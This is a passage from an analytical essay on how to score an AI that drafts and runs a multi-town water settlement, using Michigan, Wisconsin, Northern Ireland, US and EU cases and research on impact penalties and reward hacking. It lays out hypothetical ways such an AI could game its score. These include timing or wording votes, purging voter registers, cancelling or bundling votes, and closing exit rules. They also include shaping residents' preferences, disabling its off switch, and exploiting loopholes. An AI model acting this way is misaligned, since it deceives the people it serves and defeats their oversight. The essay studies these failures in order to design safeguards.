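Several features of this design would help a scorer. Representatives of the people who live under the rules hold the vote, although the parties to the treaty are the United Kingdom and the European Union. The two-year delay after a refusal answers part of Madison's objection, because the law does not end suddenly and businesses have time to adjust. A majority of 57 percent of the votes cast also counts for less than broad agreement would.

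The reward for broad agreement may still be too small to influence an agent that is being scored. Suppose that an AI earns one point for each year that a vote secures, and that it has a reliable majority with a 90 percent chance of winning any later vote. A simple majority now earns it four points for certain and an expected 3.6 more from the next vote, for a total of 7.6, while cross-community support earns it eight. The AI would not do much for a dissatisfied minority to gain another 0.4 points. If each year secured by a simple majority earned only half a point, that route would earn an expected 3.8 points instead of 7.6, and winning over the minority to earn eight would be worth some effort.

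A drawback is that every group whose support earns a bonus can hold out for a payment. A town that is content with the arrangement might still threaten to vote no unless the others pay its upkeep charges. Some of that is ordinary bargaining, and the scorer may have to tolerate it to learn what the minority thinks.

### What a "no" in Michigan meant

On November 3, 2026, Michigan asked its voters whether to convene elected delegates in 2027 "to draft a general revision of the State Constitution", and they voted no. WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) reported on election night that 75.6 percent were against, with 16 percent of the votes counted. The state's canvassers certified the election on November 23, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General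 Election* (2026). Voters had also said no in 1978, 1994 and 2010, with 77, 72 and 67 percent against.

About three-quarters of Michigan's voters rejected a constitutional convention, but they were not necessarily reaffirming the constitution of 1963. People can oppose a convention for reasons that have little to do with the constitution. Before the vote, Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) noted that a convention takes time and money, opens every part of state government to lobbying, and may fail anyway if voters reject the draft. House (2026) reported in *Michigan elections* that a coalition of labor, business and advocacy groups spent nearly $3 million opposing a convention. The coalition warned that special interests might overturn provisions that voters had added, such as the abortion rights amendment of 2022. An official of the state's Chamber of Commerce predicted "years of uncertainty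 and gridlock".

Some reasons for voting no do amount to support for the constitution. CBS News' *Michigan voters to decide on state constitutional convention. Here's what that means* (2026) summarizes one of the opponents' arguments, that the constitution had been flexible enough to adapt and there was no pressing need for a new one. Someone who voted no to protect the 2022 amendment presumably likes the constitution at least as amended. Michigan's voters can also change it one topic at a time, so a person who wants a particular reform doesn't need a convention. But someone who thinks the constitution is bad also votes no if they expect the delegates to write a worse one. In the terms used earlier, that voter stays because $o - c$ is low, and a campaign that makes the convention look more frightening produces more such votes.

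The answer may also depend on who is likely to run the convention. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s* observes that parties and interest groups may change their position on the question as the balance of power shifts. In 2026 Ballotpedia listed two Republican legislators as supporters.

Voters defeated all 22 convention questions on state ballots from 2000 to 2022, with an average of 64 percent against. Rhode Island's voters rejected one in 2024, with 62.4 percent against, according to the state's official results for the *2024 General Election* (2024). This is another reason to discount the result, because it seems unlikely that all these constitutions enjoyed the same approval, and a question that always gets the same answer is a poor way to tell them apart. The margin may be slightly informative, since New Hampshire's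 question failed in 2002 with 49 percent in favor and New York's in 2017 with 17 percent.

A scorer could learn more from the same vote by asking residents two questions: whether the settlement should continue as it stands, and whether the towns should open talks on a new one. A resident who answers no to both is unhappy with the settlement but afraid of the alternative. Michigan's ballot does not distinguish such residents from contented ones.

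### When staying home counts as a vote

A 2011 Wisconsin law known as Act 10 required most public-sector unions to win a vote every year to keep representing their members in bargaining. A union needed yes votes from at least 51 percent of all workers in the bargaining unit, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. A county judge struck down much of the law in December 2024, but the ruling was put on hold during the state's appeal.

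If 450 workers in a unit of 1,000 vote for the union, 150 vote against it and 400 don't vote, the union loses with three-quarters of the votes cast, because 45 percent of the whole unit is not enough. The 400 may be hostile, content or busy, but the rule counts them all as opponents. It errs in the same direction as the replaced payment card, which also drops people who never decided to leave.

The argument for such a rule is that a few voters should not decide for everyone. If 40 of 1,000 eligible people vote for the union and 10 vote against, the other 950 have hardly reaffirmed anything. A minimum turnout would address this with less damage, but opponents could then try to make the vote fail by staying away. Counting approval only if at least, say, a third of everyone eligible votes yes avoids that problem, because opponents then gain nothing by abstaining.

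Abstention hurts whichever side needs a majority of all voters. Before 1960, a convention in Michigan required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)*, so skipping the question had the same effect as voting no. In 1898 the proposal failed even though 56 percent of those who answered the question voted yes. A convention proposal failed the same way in Maryland in 2010, when 48.1 percent of all voters said yes, 40.3 percent said no, and the rest left the question blank. Abstentions protected the existing constitution in both states, whereas in Wisconsin they could cause a union to lose its standing. A scorer who saw only "reaffirmed" or "not reaffirmed" would therefore learn more about the counting rule than about what the parties wanted.

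### When expiry has no effect

Congress often writes an end date into the law that authorizes a federal program, so that it has to review the program before renewing it. But Congress sets funding separately, in yearly appropriations, and it can fund a program whose authorization has expired. The Congressional Budget Office reports every year on such funding, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, Congress kept funding veterans' medical care after the authorization expired in 1998.

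This looks like Jefferson's scheme without the consequence for failing to renew. The rules of the House of Representatives forbid spending on unauthorized programs, but the House regularly waives them. The end dates remain in the law, but a scorer who awarded points for a sunset clause would be rewarding a formality.

Lapsed authorizations are hard to interpret. Congress still votes to fund the programs, so they do not continue through inertia alone. But members vote on very large bills that fund many programs together, and a member who would end one program will rarely vote down the whole bill to do it. A lapse also doesn't show that Congress has turned against a program, as the veterans' hospitals make clear. The scorer should treat a missed reaffirmation as missing data, withhold credit for the years it would have covered, and then try to find out by other means, such as the sealed survey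 described earlier, whether the parties still want the arrangement.

### The same towns under four rules

Two invented towns of 1,000 voters each show how much the choice of rule matters. The lukewarm town always has 450 voters who would keep the water settlement, 150 who would end it and 400 who never vote. In the other town, 600 voters want the settlement and 300 do not for the first five years. From the start of year 6, 300 want it and 600 do not.

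Suppose a scorer follows each town separately for 16 years and gives a point for each year in which the settlement is in force and covered by the founding agreement or a successful vote. The Northern Irish rule requires a vote every four years, and a refusal takes effect two years later. The Michigan rule requires a single vote, at the end of year 16, on whether to reopen the settlement. The Wisconsin rule requires a vote at the end of every year, with approval by 51 percent of all voters. Under the federal rule, the founding agreement authorizes the settlement for four years, and the water keeps flowing after that even though nobody renews the authorization.

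| Rule | Lukewarm town: years in force | Lukewarm town: points | Town that changes its mind: years in force | Town that changes its mind: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Ireland | 16 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Michigan | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| US federal programs | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The second town wanted the settlement for five years. The Wisconsin rule comes closest, with 6 points, but it also ends the lukewarm town's settlement after one year, although three-quarters of those who voted wanted to keep it. The Michigan rule gives credit for 11 years that the second town did not want. Under the federal rule both towns get a modest score of 4, but the score no longer depends on what either town thinks.

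The Northern Irish rule does best on these numbers. It gives the lukewarm town full credit and credits the other town with three years too many. The ranking depends on the example, and the rule would do even better with a town that changed its mind just before a vote. A plain duration score would give 16 points in every row where the settlement survives, so withholding credit for uncovered years changes the score only under the Northern Irish and federal rules.

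An AI that drafts the settlement and is rewarded according to this score would always choose the Michigan rule. The scorer therefore has to set the interval, the threshold and the consequence of refusal, or let the towns set them without the AI's advice.

### Winning the vote without winning consent

The easiest way to manipulate a reaffirmation vote is to choose its date. Suppose that support for the settlement averages 48 percent but varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 4 points. An AI that must accept a random month will usually lose. If it can wait for the best of twelve months, and the monthly movements are independent, it can expect support of about 54.5 percent. It might, for example, hold the vote in a wet spring, when the reservoir is full. To prevent this, the founding text can fix the month in advance, or an official can draw it by lot shortly before the vote.

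An end date can also move because someone edits it. In 2023 Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, used his partial veto on a budget bill to delete the "20" and the hyphen from "2024-25", so that yearly increases in school funding would run until 2425 (Isthmus, *2-1 count on constitutional referendums*, 2026). The state's supreme court upheld the change 4-3. Voters narrowly approved a limit on the veto power in November 2026. An AI with drafting rights could edit the dates in a reaffirmation clause the same way, so a scorer should store the original dates where the AI cannot reach them.

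Wording matters when voters have little time. Isthmus also spoke with voters in Madison who found the three constitutional questions on that ballot confusing, and one suspected the wording was meant to mislead. A few interviews cannot show how many votes the wording changed, but an AI could test thousands of phrasings on simulated voters before proposing one. "Should the towns abandon their water settlement?" will probably get a different answer from "Should the towns look for better terms?" The scorer can write the question once, in neutral words, and use it unchanged at every vote. If there are enough voters, half could get a reversed version, in which "yes" means that the settlement should end. A large difference in support for the settlement between the two halves would show that the wording affected many votes.

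Congress bundles expired federal programs into large spending bills, and an AI could deliberately bundle a settlement's renewal with something more popular. If one ballot question renews the settlement and also pays each household a $200 rebate, a resident who dislikes the settlement may well vote for the money. To prevent this, the question must concern only continuation, and the AI may not schedule gifts near the vote. The second rule is harder to enforce, because a good settlement should deliver genuine cuts in upkeep charges. To tell such a cut from a gift, the scorer could check whether the benefit lasts for the whole next term.

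An AI can also wear voters out with frequent votes. Wisconsin's voters have faced 11 constitutional amendments since 2023, and if a town had to vote every quarter on the settlement, its annexes and its map, soon only the water engineers and a few of their opponents would vote. Under a rule that counts only the votes cast, low turnout helps the better-organized side, and an AI that sends out the reminders can make sure that is its own side. Under a rule like Wisconsin's, low turnout would hurt the AI, which might then prefer a single vote with heavy publicity. Limiting the number of votes and publishing the turnout beside the result would reduce the problem under either rule.

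The fallback probably influences the vote most, because a voter who fears what follows a refusal will approve almost anything. During the Michigan campaign, Protect MI Constitution from Special Interests (2026) said in a leaflet that a convention would cost nearly $80 million, and stated without qualification that it would privatize public schools and cut their funding. The state Senate's fiscal agency estimated the cost at about $10.2 million, not counting any special elections. When the group made its claim about schools, voters had not yet chosen any delegates, and they would have had to approve the finished draft before it took effect.

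In that campaign the fallback only sounded frightening, but an AI that drafts a settlement can make it truly dangerous, for instance with a clause that shuts the valves the morning after a refusal. Nearly everyone would then vote to reaffirm because they need water, so the vote wouldn't show whether they would otherwise choose the settlement. A delay like Northern Ireland's two years, with supply guaranteed at the old price, lets voters refuse without losing their water. The scorer should fix that delay at the start and have someone independent publish an estimate of what voters would lose by refusing. An AI could also influence voters' opinions directly over many years, which a rule about ballots cannot prevent.

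Finally, somebody has to decide who may vote. In the lukewarm town, 450 supporters out of 1,000 voters fall short of 51 percent. If the AI maintains the register and removes 120 people who have not voted lately, the same 450 are 51.1 percent of 880, and the settlement passes although nobody has changed their mind. The removals might look like routine maintenance. An AI could also add friendly voters, such as seasonal workers whose employer depends on the reservoir. The scorer should take the register from a body that has no stake in the result, and should recalculate each vote using the previous vote's register. If the result changes, someone should check who was added or removed.

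This assumes the vote takes place. Ballotpedia reports that Oklahoma is supposed to ask its voters about a constitutional convention every 20 years, but officials have not put the question on the ballot since 1970. An agent that can quietly cancel the vote doesn't need to win it, which is a reason to penalize changes to the schedule.

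## Penalizing changes to enforcers and revision channels

The tests described so far depend on other people to process a town's exit notice, hold the reaffirmation vote on schedule and let the examiner speak to the councils. An AI that changes who does these jobs, or the rules for doing them, can defeat several tests at once. A scorer might therefore penalize the AI for the change itself, without waiting to see how it affects anybody's choices.

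The scorer first lists every enforcer, such as the water monitor, and every revision channel, such as the exit procedure, and records the state of each. Every year, the scorer subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the current state and a *baseline*, the state of affairs that serves for comparison:

$$\text{points in year } t = f_t - \beta\, d(s_t; s'_t).$$

As before, $f_t$ is 1 if the settlement is in force. The recorded state is $s_t$, the baseline is $s'_t$, $d$ is the distance between them, and $\beta$ sets the price of a unit of distance. The form comes from AI research on side effects, and its use on settlements is an invented extension. For the three towns, the list might look like this:

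| Item | What the scorer records | A change that should cost points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | Who names the water monitor, and for how long | The AI's operator gains the right to name the monitor |
| Budgets | The monitor's funding and who approves it | A cut leaves nobody to process exit notices |
| Voting thresholds | Votes needed to amend, suspend or leave, and who may call a vote | Leaving takes three towns' consent instead of one town's decision |
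| Notice periods | Time from notice to the last obligation | One year becomes three |
| Access to information | Who can see meter readings and accounts | A town can no longer check its neighbors' water use |

Weakening enforcement can do harm, just as strengthening it can. For instance, cutting a court's jurisdiction may expose a town that has already left the arrangement.

### Choosing a baseline

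The effect of such a penalty depends heavily on the baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines using software agents that move around small grids. It scored each agent from 0 (unwanted behavior) to 1 (intended behavior) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which for a settlement means the rules on the day of signing. This baseline can penalize the agent for changes that others make. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent earns a reward for walking to a goal square. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline and two of the three distance measures, agents took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues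 call this *interference*. An AI with a starting-state baseline could lose points whenever the towns changed their own notice period, so it would have a reason to obstruct them.

The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. It removes the reason to interfere, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in a second grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a reward. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, and under most versions of the penalty the agent lifted it off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt. This is known as *offsetting*. Suppose the regional authority pays the AI a bonus for cutting a notice period from ten years to one. If the distance measure counts every difference, the AI has a reason to collect the bonus and then get the ten years restored.

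The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later doesn't reduce the penalty. With this baseline, no version of the penalty led agents to put the vase back.

But comparing only the next moment would miss *delayed effects*. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next moment, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures, one with the action and one without it, and compare them at every step. The agent does nothing more in either future. For example, in year 4 an AI might get the towns to adopt a clause that triples the notice period in year 9. The notice period hasn't changed on the day of adoption, so only comparing the two futures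 reveals the effect.

### Measuring the distance

One measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this measure gives every irreversible act the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In another grid, an agent had to move a box that blocked its way. It could push the box aside or take a shorter route that left the box stuck in a corner. With this measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline the penalty used.

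*Relative reachability* takes account of how much the agent has closed off. It is the average loss, over all possible states, in how easily one can reach each state:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, and $R(x; y)$ measures how easily one can get from $x$ to $y$. It is 1 if $x = y$, falls with each additional step required, and is 0 if $y$ is unreachable from $x$. The maximum with zero means that only losses of reachability count.

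In a simple example, one town has two possible states, in the settlement and out of it, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year. Under the original one-year notice period, the reachability of being out is 0.9. If the notice period grows to three years, reachability falls to $0.9^3 = 0.73$, and the distance is half of the difference, or about 0.09. If leaving requires consent that the other towns never give, reachability falls to 0 and the distance is 0.45. The AI's penalty is therefore about five times as large for the second change as for the first.

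The scorer has to apply this measure to the towns' options, whereas Krakovna and colleagues applied it to the agent's. In one of their experiments, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only lost options didn't prevent this, presumably because an agent that stays on has lost none. Penalties that also counted gained options did prevent it. If the scorer measures the towns' options, an AI that makes itself harder to dismiss is penalized for taking an option away from them.

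These experiments are a proof of concept in tiny worlds with a perfect simulator. The exact measure is too slow to compute in anything much larger. A list of a dozen rules may be small enough, but there is no perfect simulator of three town councils.

### When doing nothing is not safe

Both inaction baselines work best if doing nothing is harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing can be disastrous for an AI driving on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that if doing nothing means a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If an AI running the settlement's secretariat did nothing, nobody would forward exit notices at all, so forwarding them six months late would look like an improvement.

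Lindner and colleagues also argue that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Similarly, an AI that suspended exits while engineers repaired a dam would gain nothing by lifting the suspension afterward.

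For a settlement, a caretaker may be a better baseline than inaction. The scorer would estimate what the rules would be if a secretary with no stake in the outcome had followed the founding procedures and carried out whatever the parties decided without the AI's prompting. This caretaker would forward notices on time, lift temporary suspensions and accept the towns' own reforms. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe default takes expert knowledge and is not always feasible. Designing one should be easier for a settlement than for a car, because the founders have already written down most of the procedures.

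Later researchers have kept the idea of a baseline and worked on other parts of the method. For example, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the size of the penalty after each step according to whether the agent has just caused harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A settlement that never departs from its baseline avoids the penalty but may still be bad.

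### Removing the incentive

With a penalty, the AI still gains something from the change, but the penalty is meant to be larger than the gain. In the earlier example, the unanimous-consent rule was worth about 43 extra points over fifty years. A designer could instead define the score so that the AI gains nothing by changing the rule.

*Causal influence diagrams* show where such gains can arise. They are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its reward and everything else. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

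Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but is still rewarded for posts the user would have liked anyway.

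In the reservoir case, two paths lead from the AI's action to its score:

- action → better terms → towns want to stay → settlement lasts → score
- action → stricter enforcer or exit rule → settlement lasts → score

The designer wants to keep the first path and cut the second. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if the right reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The membership of a monitoring board seems to fit that description. A *path-specific objective* credits the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate the credit, the designer sets the delicate part to the values it would have had under some default behavior.

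For the settlement, this would mean counting the years it would have lasted under the original exit rule. If a sealed survey finds that a town wanted to leave in year 6, the count stops there, even if a new rule kept the town in. The expected points from the earlier example then change:

| What the AI does at the start of year 4 | Plain duration score | Score with the original exit rule held fixed |
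| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Halves each town's chance of wanting out | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gets the unanimous-consent rule | 7.0 | 2.4 |

Better terms now earn the most, and the AI gains nothing from the rule change even before any penalty.

It is safer for a scorer to hold the exit rule fixed at its founding value than at its current value. In a small demonstration by Farquhar and colleagues, a person blocks the short way to a melting ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way for a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way for a reward of 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short way too, because the calculation holds the person's position fixed at its current value. Likewise, a scorer who fixed the exit rule at its current value would let the AI profit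 from an exit that somebody else had closed.

This approach needs a good estimate of what would have happened under the original rule. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot generally identify such effects beyond a single step, so designers have to simulate them or make further assumptions. The criterion from Everitt and colleagues also requires a correct diagram and does not measure how strong an incentive is.

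An AI with no incentive to change an enforcer may still damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A settlement could lose its monitor the same way if the monitor's staff left because the AI was doing their work. It makes sense to use both methods, because once the score has removed the AI's motive to change an enforcer, even a modest penalty gives it a reason to avoid careless damage.

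### The European Union's freeze on Russian assets

In December 2025 the European Union changed the revision channel for its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets so that the freeze would last, and its members disagreed about whether it had acted properly. The EU had imposed the freeze in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and all 27 member states had to agree every six months to renew it. On December 12, the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted an open-ended freeze by qualified majority. The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* reports that it covers about €210 billion and lasts until at least 15 states with a sufficient share of the EU's population vote to lift it.

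Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Council act by qualified majority in severe economic difficulties, without the European Parliament as co-legislator (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). The Insider's *Russia's central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* reports that the regulation is justified by the economic harm the EU would suffer if Russia could spend the money on the war. Before the freeze ends, Russia must stop its war, provide reparations to Ukraine and no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The Council would then vote on a proposal from the European Commission, which must review the regulation every year, starting by December 31, 2026.

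Supporters of the change were worried about vetoes. Under the old rule, Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it, and Russia could then have taken the money home, where the EU could not have frozen it again.

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the method unlawful. Belgium, where most of the assets are, voted for the regulation but joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Their worry has some basis, since by Kreilinger's count the Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 in the twelve years before 2022 and six in 2022 and 2023. Some who object to the method may still want the result. The European Parliament supported defense loans but went to court over the regulation on them, which was another use of Article 122.

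The Russian central bank sued in the EU's General Court on February 27, 2026. It argues that another article of the treaty, Article 215, required unanimity, and that the regulation denies it any judicial protection of its property, according to *Bank of Russia challenges regulation that blocks transfer of assets*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. In October the court let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief take part in the case, according to *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. A separate ruling on profits from the assets, covered in Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026), does not settle whether the December regulation was lawful.

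Nobody was scoring this decision. If an agent had arranged it to earn a one-off bonus for keeping the freeze in place into 2026, the penalty would depend on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the scorer compares the new rule with | When the agent pays | What the agent then has reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The unanimity rule of 2022 | Every year, whoever made the change | Resist later reforms that depart further from the 2022 rule |
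| Inaction, if a veto was coming | No freeze, with the money back in Russia | Every year | Collect the bonus, then get the assets released |
| Inaction, if others would have made the same change | The new rule | Never | Nothing |
| Stepwise inaction | The unanimity rule at the next renewal | Once, in December 2025 | Nothing further |

The second row repeats the problem in the vase experiment. An agent that saves the freeze keeps incurring a penalty for it, and can end the penalty only by undoing its work. The second and third rows also show how much the inaction baseline depends on a guess about what 27 governments would have done.

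The distance depends on whose options the scorer counts. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, keeping the assets and releasing them, and ignore discounting. Before the change, a single state could get the assets released. Now it can't, so it has lost half a unit of reachability. A group of states large enough for a qualified majority has lost nothing, if the Commission will propose whatever the group wants. The group could already release the assets, and now it can also keep them despite a veto. Supporters and critics can therefore both be right about whether the change preserved the members' choices. A scorer who uses the lowest figure for any party, as suggested earlier for the openness weight, would side with the critics and penalize the change.

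### When the existing rules are bad

The main objection to penalizing changes is that it protects whatever rules happen to exist. Unanimity among 27 governments may be a poor rule for an emergency. In the reservoir case, the monitor may be corrupt or the notice period far too long, and an AI that helped the towns fix either problem would lose points.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar fault in side-effect penalties. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses the reaction that releases the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release a greater mass of harmless waste. Likewise, a penalty that only counted altered rules would deter ten useful clarifications more than one disastrous amendment.

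The scorer can respond by penalizing only changes that leave some party with fewer options. Relative reachability already works this way. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference can hinder an agent from making desirable changes. But a change that gives one party more options often leaves another with fewer. For example, a shorter notice period lets a town that wants to leave do so sooner, which reduces the assurance of the town that paid for the pipes.

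The scorer has no neutral way to settle such conflicts, so it seems better to let the parties settle them. The penalty can exempt any change they approve under the old rules. The old rules have to govern the approval because otherwise an AI could get the voting threshold lowered first and then use the lower threshold to pass everything else.

Whether the asset freeze should be exempt depends on what counts as the old rules. If they are the renewal procedure, the change needed unanimity and should not be exempt, since Hungary's government opposed it. If they are the EU's treaties as a whole, the Council used a power that all 27 states had already accepted, provided that Article 122 covers the case. The General Court may decide whether it does. Until then, a scorer could withhold the points for the years since December 2025 without cancelling them.

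An AI might also persuade the parties to approve a bad change. The towns in Settlement B may have voted for the unanimous-consent rule under their existing rules, in which case the exemption would cover it. But the scoring doesn't have to reward the AI for the change. If the scorer waives the penalty but keeps the original exit cost as the reference, the AI loses no points when the towns bind themselves more tightly, but it doesn't get full credit for the years that follow.

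### Why a penalty cannot stand alone

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied penalties in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards for its own attempts. Their motivating case was agents that make phone calls for people and must respect rules such as business hours. In their method, a program checks every action against fixed rules and subtracts points for specific bad actions, while the agent still earns a reward for completing the task. On a benchmark of real computer commands, agents trained only on the outcome committed 3.71 violations per attempt. Agents also trained with the penalty committed 0.66 and took about three times as many productive actions. Both groups completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that the penalty reduces violations than that agents can avoid violations while completing tasks.

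The penalty failed when the agent had nothing else to learn from. In three training runs on mathematical proofs, Li and Shi penalized faulty steps and gave no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no mistakes. They call this the *inaction trap*. Adding credit for correct steps, still without a reward for the finished proof, prevented this collapse in only one run of three.

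An outcome reward may fail to prevent the trap when the task is hard. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so their scores differ only in the penalty, and the method reinforces the attempt that did least.

An AI that could only lose points would score best by brokering no settlements. The penalty therefore has to be combined with points that the AI can realistically earn for years in which the parties voluntarily continue the arrangement. Even then, a badly chosen rule can discourage useful actions. In simulated airline customer service, a rule requiring confirmation before certain actions soon led the agent to stop taking them. An AI that must consult every town before proposing an amendment might likewise stop proposing amendments, including ones the towns need.

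The rules in the study also differ from exit rules because Li and Shi chose constraints that do not determine whether the task succeeds. An AI can directly raise a duration score by closing the exit, so the penalty has to outweigh the incentive that the score creates. Their success with penalties may not carry over to that case, which is another reason to remove the incentive first.

### Changes that the list misses

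Li and Shi advise designers to penalize only actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent can always avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. In the reservoir case, an AI could exploit this without abolishing the monitor, by leaving a vacancy unfilled, letting the budget request miss its deadline or allowing exit notices to pile up. A stepwise baseline doesn't penalize these omissions, because they are exactly what it assumes the AI will do. The caretaker baseline does penalize them, provided that the founding text turns each duty into something an outsider can check, such as forwarding a notice within five days. Li and Shi also pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action, so the AI could earn a small credit for each notice it forwards on time.

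An AI could also work through bodies not on the list, such as a new committee that has to certify a departing town's accounts. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, show that language models can learn to find such gaps. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later corrections removed, and trained a model to score well under each without telling it to look for loopholes. In the systems based on real regulations, the model rediscovered about 61 percent of the loopholes that lawmakers had later closed, using strategies that complied with the wording of the rules.

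Each time the model found a loophole, Liu and colleagues added a rule against it, and the model moved on to subtler ones. Larger penalties slowed the search but did not stop it. A scorer should therefore expect any fixed list to become outdated. Treating every new body with power over exit or enforcement as a change would help. The auditor's practice exit described earlier would also help, because it measures the total delay whichever body causes it.

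The baseline does not protect against anything the AI does before the scorer records that baseline. An AI that drafts the founding text can name a friendly chair for the monitoring board and set a high threshold for amendments, and the penalty will then apply to changing either. The scorer could instead take the baseline from comparable settlements that people drafted without any reward for duration, and ask the towns to justify each departure from it. Somebody other than the AI should also estimate what would have happened without the AI. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that an agent that measures impact with its own model of the world has an incentive to distort that model.

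Naiff and Goel also discuss how an agent can get around some penalties on gaining power by creating a second agent or persuading a human to act for it. A penalty on changes to listed enforcers and revision channels is less vulnerable to this, because raising a voting threshold counts as a change no matter who proposed it. But the scorer still has to decide whether the AI was responsible. If a councillor proposes the change after months of friendly advice from the AI, the minutes will show only the councillor's name. Penalizing the AI whenever a revision channel narrows during its term would avoid having to decide who was responsible, but it would bring back the problem of interference, because the AI would then have to stop towns from tightening their own rules.

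Responsibility would be easier to judge if the scorer could read a complete log of the AI's conversations with officials. The log would help less if the AI had spent years talking to the residents and they had come to want the stricter rule themselves.

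## When the scored AI changes what the parties want

Suppose the regional authority has adopted every safeguard described so far. Any town can leave on a year's notice, the neighboring district sells water at its original price, and an independent official holds the reaffirmation vote on a fixed date. But for eight years the AI has also written the settlement's newsletter and answered residents' questions about their water. Support for staying has grown. The people who vote yes can leave and are paying attention, but they sincerely want to stay, partly because of what the AI told them.

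The voluntary test misses this because it takes the value of staying, $s$, as given. In the earlier example, a town valued its settlement at 50 and would have got 55 by leaving on the original terms. If the AI persuades the town to value the settlement at 56, the town passes the test, although its water, its charges and its alternatives are the same as before. One repair is to give $s$ a star too and require

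$$s^* \ge o^* - c^*,$$

where $s^*$ is the value the town would put on staying if the AI had not influenced its preferences. This treats all three terms alike, but it may be too strict. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as living under a settlement that works well.

### Earlier selves and later selves

Most models of reinforcement learning give an agent one fixed reward function, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the function change. It adds a variable $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Two versions of the same person may therefore disagree about what the AI should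 do.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. The first time it does, Bob rates the experience at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, its total after $T$ exposures is

$$-100 + 100\,(T-1).$$

The total is zero after two exposures and 100 after three, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead does best by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple models in which preferences can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward the AI can get in the long run is higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

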